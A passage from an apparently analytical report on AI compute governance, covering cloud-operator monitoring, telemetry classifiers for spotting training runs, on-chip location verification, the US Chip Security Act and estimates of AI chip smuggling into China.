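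Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, is the most awkward of the four. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power but listed no owner or user for the chips. The Malaysian authorities could presumably find out by asking DayOne, the company whose name is on the data centre, but a foreign government would need their help. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that duties on cloud operators will succeed only if many countries adopt them, because developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules. In 2024 this was mostly a future risk, but several of the sites where it could happen are now running or under construction.

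### Operators that are also developers

Heim and colleagues note that governments rely on AI companies to report on themselves, even though these companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Cloud operators are appealing as monitors because they could check those reports against their own billing records.

That works for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. It doesn't work for Google DeepMind, for Meta's AI laboratory or for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each of these five used at the end of 2025:

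| Developer | H100 equivalents used | Where most of it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 996,000 | Its own data centres |
| xAI | 615,000 | Its own data centres |

The three developers that mostly use their own or their parent company's machines account for 52 per cent of the total, so roughly half of frontier compute had no outside operator to ask for information. The individual estimates have wide margins, and the real share could be well above or below half.

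Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem. They count any firm that supplies large-scale compute as a provider, even if it supplies only itself, and say that an AI company should not be able to escape its duties by calling its use internal. A law could be written that way, and Meta's data-centre division would then have to report on Meta's AI division. This would close the legal gap, but one company would write both sets of records, so regulators would still have no independent source. An inspector who wanted to check the records would have to go into Meta, which is a form of developer oversight. Heim and colleagues propose their scheme as a complement to rules on developers.

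Some outside evidence would remain. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to xAI, the power company knows how much electricity Colossus 2 uses, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. This evidence helps establish how big the site is, but nobody could use it to tell a training run from ordinary use of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

xAI also shows how quickly the roles can change. Its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had about 280,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025. By late November 2026 it had 1,475,000, the most of any site in the world according to Epoch AI. Meanwhile SpaceX had started renting out capacity. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts, Anthropic agreed to take the whole of the older Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. For that capacity Anthropic now has an outside operator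 that could keep records on it, but the operator is a direct competitor. Anthropic would have good reason to object if SpaceX were told to look closely at its training runs.

It is unclear whether independent operators will cover more or less of the frontier in the future. Their coverage will grow if OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, keep renting it. But developers can more easily afford their own compute as they become more successful, and both companies are reportedly interested in investing in it. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

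Ownership can be unclear even at a single site. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta's Hyperion data centre will have a similar arrangement. Epoch AI informally assigns such sites to the technology company, which is reasonable for its purposes. A statute would need to be stricter and assign responsibility to the company that controls the machines. Otherwise, a developer could put its chips into a joint venture and argue that someone else was responsible.

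### Are large sites easier to find than developers?

Supporters of compute monitoring can reply that ownership hardly matters if the sites are easy to find. A start-up can hide in an ordinary office, but the five largest AI data centres each draw more than 600 megawatts. Barnett, for instance, writes that most AI computing power is in "relatively few large data centers", which would make it much easier to track.

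The reply is right about the very largest sites. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, satellite images and building permits. When it doesn't know the number of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power needs from visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A government should do considerably better, because it could also demand permits, electricity contracts and leases, which Epoch AI cannot.

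There are more large sites than "relatively few" suggests. In September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86, and its *AI data centers* puts their combined share of the world's AI compute at 44 per cent. Some of the rest must be in large data centres that Epoch AI had not yet added (its list had 99 by late November), but it warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and together account for a significant amount of power. Coverage of China is particularly incomplete. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

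Finding a building also doesn't reveal who is using it. In June, Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to become the world's largest site in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100 equivalents. QTS leases out data centres, and Epoch AI listed no owner or user for the chips. An American regulator could easily find out by asking QTS, but it would have more trouble in a country that won't answer its questions.

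The importance of small sites depends on the size of the training run a regulator wants to catch. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and its chips work at a third of full speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, needs about 4,000 H100s. At the roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip that CoreWeave's filings imply, those would draw 6 megawatts. A run ten times larger needs about 39,000 H100s and 57 megawatts, or about 45 megawatts with the newer chips at OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas. Both runs would fit into data centres of the size that Epoch AI has trouble finding. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 450 megawatts even with the newer chips, and very few sites in the world could hold it.

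So searching for large sites is a good way to find the next record-breaking model, but a poor way to find models at the EU's threshold. Developers may also learn to split a single training run across several places. Barnett worries that a developer could combine many clusters, each small enough to be exempt from monitoring. He suggests that a government could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, cap their memory, ask internet providers to look for the traffic they would have to exchange, or have its intelligence agencies uncover the operation directly. He concedes that a competent adversary might hide the traffic from the providers.

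## What can a cloud operator see of its customers' AI work?

A cloud operator knows which chips each customer rents and for how long, and it can usually measure how heavily the customer uses them. From these records it can estimate how much compute a customer has used and make a good guess at whether the customer is training a model or running one. It cannot find out what the model can do, or whether anyone has tested it, without access to the customer's code and data.

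### Four roles for cloud operators

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for the companies that supply AI compute:

| Role | What the operator does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects buildings, machines and networks against theft and sabotage | Guards, firewalls and access controls |
| Keeping records | Stores data on who used how much compute | Data it already holds |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how much compute the work takes | Mostly data it already holds, but code and training data for any finer detail |
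| Enforcing | Limits a customer's access or ends it | Control of the customer's account |

Keeping records is the easiest of these because operators already collect the data to bill customers, detect fraud and fix faults. Lawmakers would mainly have to decide which records operators must keep and when they must hand them over. Verifying a customer's claims about its work takes more effort because the operator has to compare them with the records. For example, if a customer says it trained several small models, the operator would check that the chips ran several jobs and not one large one.

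Operators can already suspend an account, but they can't block one particular model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it. Suspending a large developer's account might stop a suspicious training run but also shut down the products the developer runs on the same machines. Heim and colleagues mention milder steps, such as cutting the number of chips the customer can use or stopping a single job.

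Securing systems matters because a stolen model can run anywhere, though it gives a regulator no information. The usual protections will stop most opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but Heim and colleagues think these protections are almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state.

### The signals in an operator's records

Operators have several kinds of technical data, and they differ in how much they reveal:

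| Signal | What it helps to establish | Do operators already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes, for billing |
| Network layout and traffic between servers | Which chips worked together on one job | Yes, for maintenance |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and in what rhythm | Yes, for maintenance |
| Utilisation of chips and their memory | How steadily the chips work and roughly how many operations they perform | Some do |
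| Operations counted by numerical precision | Whether the work is AI or scientific computing, and how much compute it takes | Rarely |
| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is training, and on what | No |

The last column is based on operators' public privacy policies and six interviews Heim and colleagues held with operators between October 2023 and February 2024. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise rates billing and usage records as ready to use today.

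The middle rows depend on how the customer rents. The operator often runs its own software on each server and can take readings from it. But some customers rent bare machines and install all the software themselves. The operator then has trouble reading the chips' utilisation, though it still runs the network and pays for the electricity.

Billing records are enough for a first screening of customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. The largest developers now also use huge numbers of chips to answer users' questions, so an operator needs other signals to tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users.

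### Telling training from inference

Training on many chips draws power in a regular cycle. In each step, all the chips calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the length of this cycle at about one second. Inference has no such cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch while others finish.

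A training run uses its chips at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchanges little data with the internet. During inference, chip use rises and falls with demand, and users' questions and the model's answers constantly travel over the internet.

An operator could write rules based on these differences or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Supporters of compute monitoring often cite a classifier that was 95 per cent accurate on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment did not measure that.

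Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran 3,430 neural-network training jobs on the cluster and labelled each with the network's name. The networks came in 26 versions from ten families, mostly image models, with some language models and models of molecules. Software logged seven readings from each chip, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw. The challenge was to name the network from these readings. Tang and colleagues named it correctly up to 93 per cent of the time from one minute of data. They did worse with the first minute of a job, possibly because the readings are much the same for every network while the data loads.

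Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then used the whole length of each job. They cut each record into 100 or 1,000 windows, calculated the average or spread of each reading within a window, and trained standard classifiers on the results from four-fifths of 19,481 chip records. The best classifiers got at least 95 per cent of the remaining records right.

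Every job in the data was a training job, so the result can't show how well a classifier separates training from inference. The researchers ran the jobs themselves, so nobody was hiding anything. Many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have split the data by chip record rather than by job. Nearly identical records from one job could then have ended up in both the training and the test data, which would make the classifiers look better than they were. The cluster's 448 chips were several generations old. Still, the experiment establishes that routine readings contain a surprising amount of information about the work on a chip.

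Three papers from 2026 test how much a cloud operator can see of its customers' AI work, the question regulators care about. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses ordinary chip readings. Its data cover 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to AI, in more than 1,400 records and over 100 hours of readings. Kimpson and colleagues report that the classifier identifies training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, though it does considerably worse on the hardest of the deliberately disguised workloads.

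Whoever controls the machine could also falsify chip readings. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore used an external probe to measure the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. He trained a classifier on 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs to separate training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data. But the probe took ten million samples a second from one chip, and nobody is likely to fit one to every chip in a large data centre.

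Kimpson and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, a single power meter for a whole site. Their program searches the readings for the regular rise and fall in power use during a training run, and tracks this pattern as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator hid nothing, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with the meter taking only two samples a second. Such a meter could be especially useful at companies like Meta and xAI, which run their own data centres, because an inspector could install it without relying on the company's records.

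But that result comes from simulated data centres, where one big job accounted for 90 per cent of the AI work's peak power. The meter also detects any load with a similar rhythm, whether or not it is AI training. It might not reliably detect some AI training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts it towards the better ones, so much of the work is inference.

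### What a 5 per cent error rate would mean

Most alerts from a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate could still be false, because most large jobs in a data centre will be legitimate. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs that customers have wrongly declared as something else. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time on both legitimate and misdeclared jobs would flag nine or ten of those training runs. It would also flag about 50 of the 990 correctly declared jobs, so about five out of six alerts would be false. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each alert leads to a report to the authorities.

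The meter has the same problem with false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set it to raise a false alarm in one of every hundred five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so an honest site would trigger about three alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings reduces the false alarms, and there is time to do this because a large training run lasts for weeks.

Heim and colleagues would use a classifier only to decide which cases to examine more closely. The operator would first identify the customers whose hardware could train a frontier model and ask them to declare what they plan to run. It would then compare the declarations with the readings and ask customers to explain any mismatch. This seems the right use for the technology as it stands. Ansari rates workload classification as deployable now where customers cooperate, and as needing further engineering where they don't.

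### Calculating training compute

Operators can calculate the amount of compute more reliably than they can identify its purpose. The formula is:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, the job achieves 40 per cent of that, and 90 days are about 7.8 million seconds:

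10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is three times the EU's threshold, which the customer would cross on the 29th day. The job would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. An operator that kept a running total could warn a customer or a regulator well before the job crossed a threshold. Ansari cites a proposal for such warnings at set fractions of a threshold, in which the operator would count only chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data.

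The operator knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills and can look up the peak speed, but utilisation is uncertain. If it has no utilisation readings, it can assume 100 per cent to get an upper limit, which in the example is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This limit assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the limit to about 1.6 × 10^26. The operator therefore can't be sure that the customer stayed below 10^26 without knowing the numerical precision, which few operators record.

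Better measurements narrow the range of estimates. Built-in counters record how many instructions a chip has carried out, and the flow of data to and from its memory gives another estimate of the work done. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to that work.

These figures are totals for everything the customer did with the chips. The same 3 × 10^25 FLOP could be one large training run, thirty runs of 10^24 FLOP each, or three months of answering users' questions. To tell these apart, the operator has to look at which chips exchanged data and classify the work on them. If the 10,000 chips formed ten groups with no traffic between them, no single run can have used more than its own group's share of the total.

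### What stays invisible

Suppose that the operator gets all of this right and reports that a customer has trained one model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It still doesn't know:

- what data the customer used. The 2023 US order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but chips process DNA and novels in much the same way;
- what the model can do. Two developers can spend the same compute and get models of very different ability, depending on their methods and data;
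- whether the model passed its safety tests. A test is a batch of questions and answers, which looks like any other inference;
- what safeguards the developer has added, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests;
- what the developer intends to do with the model. The operator can ask, but its records can confirm only the scale and type of the work.

These are most of the things a safety regulator wants to know. A government could in principle order operators to read customers' code and data, but Heim and colleagues reject this, and operators' contracts generally allow such access only to keep the service running or to comply with the law. The operator would also be doing the work of inspecting AI developers, which takes a different kind of expertise because somebody would have to understand the code and test the model.

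### Confidential computing

Confidential computing might let customers prove some of these facts without revealing anything else. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the operator's staff cannot inspect. The hardware can sign a statement about which program ran there and what it produced. A developer could run an agreed safety test on its model in the sealed part and send the signed score to a regulator, who would never see the model. The developer might also be able to prove that it left a certain dataset out of its training.

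Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel, and cloud companies sell access to them. But in 2024, using this technology to check compliance with AI rules was still experimental. Several organisations were writing software to audit finished models this way, while audits of training were less advanced. One proposed method for verifying training data required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker, which defeats the purpose. In April 2026, Ansari judged that privacy-preserving verification was not yet good enough for international agreements.

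Even a finished system would need the developer's cooperation. A signed test result proves only that one model got one score. The regulator would still have to choose the right test, check that the developer released the tested model, and ask about any tests the developer had not submitted. Without such requirements, confidential computing would reduce what operators know, because it is normally sold to keep them from seeing their customers' work.

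### Work spread over several operators

Each operator's records cover only its own machines. Large developers already rent from several operators for ordinary commercial reasons, so no operator can add up such a customer's total compute use. A customer who wanted to avoid a threshold could also deliberately split its work among operators, as money launderers break up payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

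Heim and colleagues suggest that operators exchange limited information about their largest customers, in a standard format and with technical measures to protect the details. A government would have to set the rules, since competitors that share customer data could break antitrust law. Operators would also need to identify customers well enough to tell when different accounts belong to the same company. They should report how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a high rate can be a sign that the work is part of a larger job.

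The paper also argues that a well-chosen threshold reduces the problem. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above what existing models used, a developer would have to split the training of the next model among ten or more operators to stay below it everywhere, and few operators have enough capacity. This argument was reasonable when applied to the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP in early 2024. It doesn't help with the EU's threshold, which dozens of models have passed and which a few thousand chips can reach in three months. At that level, regulators would depend much more on the exchange of information.

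### Privacy and trade secrets

Information about the size and timing of a training run is commercially valuable. A competitor who knew that a developer had just started its largest run could guess when the next model would appear and roughly how much it would cost. More detailed readings may also reveal something about a secret design, since the MIT classifiers could identify a network from a list of known ones using temperature, power and memory use. The risk is greatest when the operator also makes AI models, as Google, Microsoft and SpaceX do.

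As their main safeguard, Heim and colleagues propose monitoring only customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. Nearly all of these customers are companies, which privacy laws such as the EU's protect less strictly than individuals. Operators would keep the detailed readings to themselves and report to the government only if they had good reason to suspect a violation or if a large run required a report. Statistics on national compute use could leave out customers' names.

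That should satisfy most customers within one country if the threshold is high. With a low threshold, operators would also have to watch universities and small companies, so one could no longer argue that only a few giants are affected.

Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because a government might use the records for spying. In 2022, US authorities used a foreign-intelligence law to demand data from more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American operator could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government. This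 would reassure allies but not customers in countries that don't trust the United States, who might move to an operator elsewhere.

Monitoring inference would be more intrusive than monitoring training. A training run is one long job by one identifiable company, whereas a popular model answers millions of people's questions, many of them sent automatically by other software. *Beyond Training* points out that checks on individual requests affect users' privacy directly, and that the law for such monitoring is less developed than the technology. An operator can avoid most of these problems by recording only how much inference a customer runs, but it can't tell from that total whether anyone is using the model to do harm.

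## Can chips report where they are and how they are used?

Recent AI chips can already confirm roughly where they are, and Nvidia has said it will require some foreign customers to use software that checks this. Recording a chip's work in a way the chip's owner cannot alter would require new hardware, which is probably more than five years from wide use.

Checks built into the chip appeal to people who doubt sellers' and operators' records, because the checks would stay with the hardware after delivery and would not depend on an operator's honesty. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed shipping them to a customer in Malaysia. A check in the chip would have gone to Shanghai with the servers. It could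 also cover companies like Meta that have no outside operator.

### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the message. The chip sends back an answer signed with a secret key that identifies the chip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

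Suppose a chip should be in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets the signed answer after 2 milliseconds. The signal took at most 1 millisecond each way. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 200 kilometres. The chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, or 38 through fibre.

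A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds might come from Shanghai, or from Johor over a slow connection, so it only gives an official a reason to ask questions.

With several landmark servers, the limits overlap and narrow down the chip's position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making such checks compulsory, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of 20 miles at best. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably separate the data centres of Singapore, Johor and Batam, which lie close together in three different countries. The check also can't show who is using the chip,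 so it can't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor over the internet.

Location checks are cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, favours the delay method over the alternatives. It estimates that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years, a figure Ansari cites. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take just under 500 servers, but adds that Nvidia would only have to update the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100s.

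### Usage counters

The H100 already counts its own arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data traffic with other chips. With these counts, a regulator would know how hard a customer's chips worked, which is the main uncertainty in estimating the customer's compute. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s rented for 90 days, each chip's counter would show about 3 × 10^21 operations, for a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP whether the customer rented from one operator or five.

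But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and they are accessible through the firmware. Ansari considers them good enough for domestic rules where operators cooperate, but the weakest of the proposed designs against someone who wants to cheat. A trustworthy version would need its own protected circuits. Even then, the total would not separate training from inference, which is also true of an operator's total.

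### Guarantee processors

A guarantee processor is a small second processor that shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. It monitors every instruction and all data passing between the chip and the outside world, so it can enforce a licence as well as keep records. A licence might allow any job up to 10^25 FLOP and require a government's approval for anything larger. The licence would expire after a set time unless the licensing authority renewed it.

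Unlike a location check or a counter, this design could help prove which data a developer used, because the processor would record a digital fingerprint of the training data. It could also help prove that the developer did not carry out some forbidden operation, by accounting for all the chip's work. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect the first versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

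There are simpler ways to enforce a licence. Under a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. Intel already sells something technically similar: processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Another design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops part of the circuit when its allowance of operations runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari suspects that each block would need more transistors than that to resist tampering as well.

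In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) base a treaty proposal partly on such limits but admit that the hardware is not ready to deploy.

### How long the hardware would take

In April 2026, Ansari rated these mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering work but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative.

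| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location check in software | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Protected usage counter | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Switching chips off remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Nvidia's software has since moved the first row closer to "currently deployable", at least for customers who cooperate.

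Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop usage counters, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If a firm had started in April 2026, enough would be in use some time between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated for that long. If it spreads to countries that don't want these features, no government will be able to insist on them everywhere.

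### Chips already installed

Much of the delay comes from the chips people already own. Nobody can add a guarantee processor to a finished chip, and data centres keep their chips for years. If each chip does as much work as in the example above, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 33,000 H100s for 90 days. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Even if every new chip had perfect controls from tomorrow, the existing chips would be enough for a very large number of such runs.

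Software can add reporting to some older chips, but whoever holds the chips has to install it. Nvidia can make installation a condition of the next sale, and if a chip later stops reporting, an inspector knows where to start asking. Someone who bought smuggled H100s two years ago has no reason to install the software, and an inspector gets no lead from chips that have never reported.

### Nvidia's own software

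Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software was to be optional, and Nvidia now offers it for free as Fleet Intelligence.

The operator installs a small program on each server. Nvidia says the program sends it readings on power, temperature, utilisation and faults. The chip also signs a set of measurements daily or on demand, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects from a genuine chip with unaltered firmware. The software estimates location from such readings and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

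The signed checks work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. An H100 can send readings but not the signed proof, even though the demonstration on H100s suggests that the chip is capable of it. The usage readings come from a program on the operator's server, so they still depend partly on the operator's honesty.

Nvidia is extending the signed checks to larger systems. Ansari noted that Nvidia's sealed computing mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June, the company presented a way to verify a whole Vera Rubin rack as one system. A rack has dozens of processors, while frontier training runs use thousands.

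On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by BIS, the US export-control office. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. If those were all B300s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or a twelfth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked Nvidia's count and that Nvidia gave no starting date. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The announcement doesn't cover foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

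### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some check on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

In early December it was not yet law, but it had a good chance of passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, and the last senator whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

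The March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has diverted the chips. It could be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic visits to the customer's site would also qualify, so the department could carry out the Act without requiring chips to report anything. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear material. The department could also waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

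The Act does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so regulators would learn nothing from it about xAI's site in Memphis or OpenAI's in Texas. It would help keep chips from a rival state but would do little to help find dangerous training runs.

The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

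Bill Foster, a member of Congress and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go much further. He plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. The bill would bring the licensing idea behind guarantee processors into American law.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is the only evidence of that conversation, but Nvidia's November announcement makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, because a check that works for 100,000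 chips whose owners volunteered may not work against smugglers.

The security of the checks depends on the secret key in each chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract it. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough for companies and smugglers if it makes cheating cost more than compliance. A state with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but repeating the work on thousands would be implausibly expensive, and the tampering should leave traces for inspectors to find. This standard is reasonable for location checks, because officials are looking for large shipments and can follow up with a visit.

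Chip firms also fear for their foreign sales. Three firms that develop tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to Congress that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and lead to bigger contracts. They acknowledged that they would profit from the law, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays a report by NBC. Neither side offers figures. For now, foreign buyers who dislike the checks have few other suppliers, since Huawei has sold hardly any AI chips outside China.

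The suspicion of hidden controls is harder to answer. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes that Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors (secret means of access) or kill switches, which the company denies. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program so that customers can confirm that it only reads data. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause quoted there says only that the Act should not be read as requiring one. Under that wording, officials could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but a company could still build one.

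That assurance is probably enough for a location check. It cannot work for guarantee processors or Foster's planned licences, which are meant to let an authority stop a chip. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the United States that power over their data centres, and notes that even international nuclear inspectors cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

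## How much computing power escapes through smuggling and offshore rental?

To get computing power that the United States bars them from buying, Chinese companies have used chips smuggled into China and rented chips in other countries. A location check can't detect the rentals. The best published estimates imply that, at the end of 2025, smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad made up about 5 per cent. The real figures could easily be half or double these.

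### Estimates of smuggled chips

All the estimates are guesses at total smuggling based on cases that journalists or prosecutors discovered. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. It assumes that chips moved either in small lots through resellers or in large orders by cloud companies that served as fronts. For each unknown, such as the number of front companies, it uses a range of plausible values based on reported cases. A computer drew values from these ranges many times and added up the chips each time, which produced a spread of possible totals.

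*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and estimates 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025 from a similar simulation. The 2025 estimate was 30 per cent higher than the previous one of 240,000 because prosecutors had announced a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the compute smuggled into China using evidence from both ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch AI counted publicly alleged cases totalling almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted this figure for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of the smuggled compute has been detected, but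 it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, and got 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 10% of the training compute acquired that year (1–40%) |
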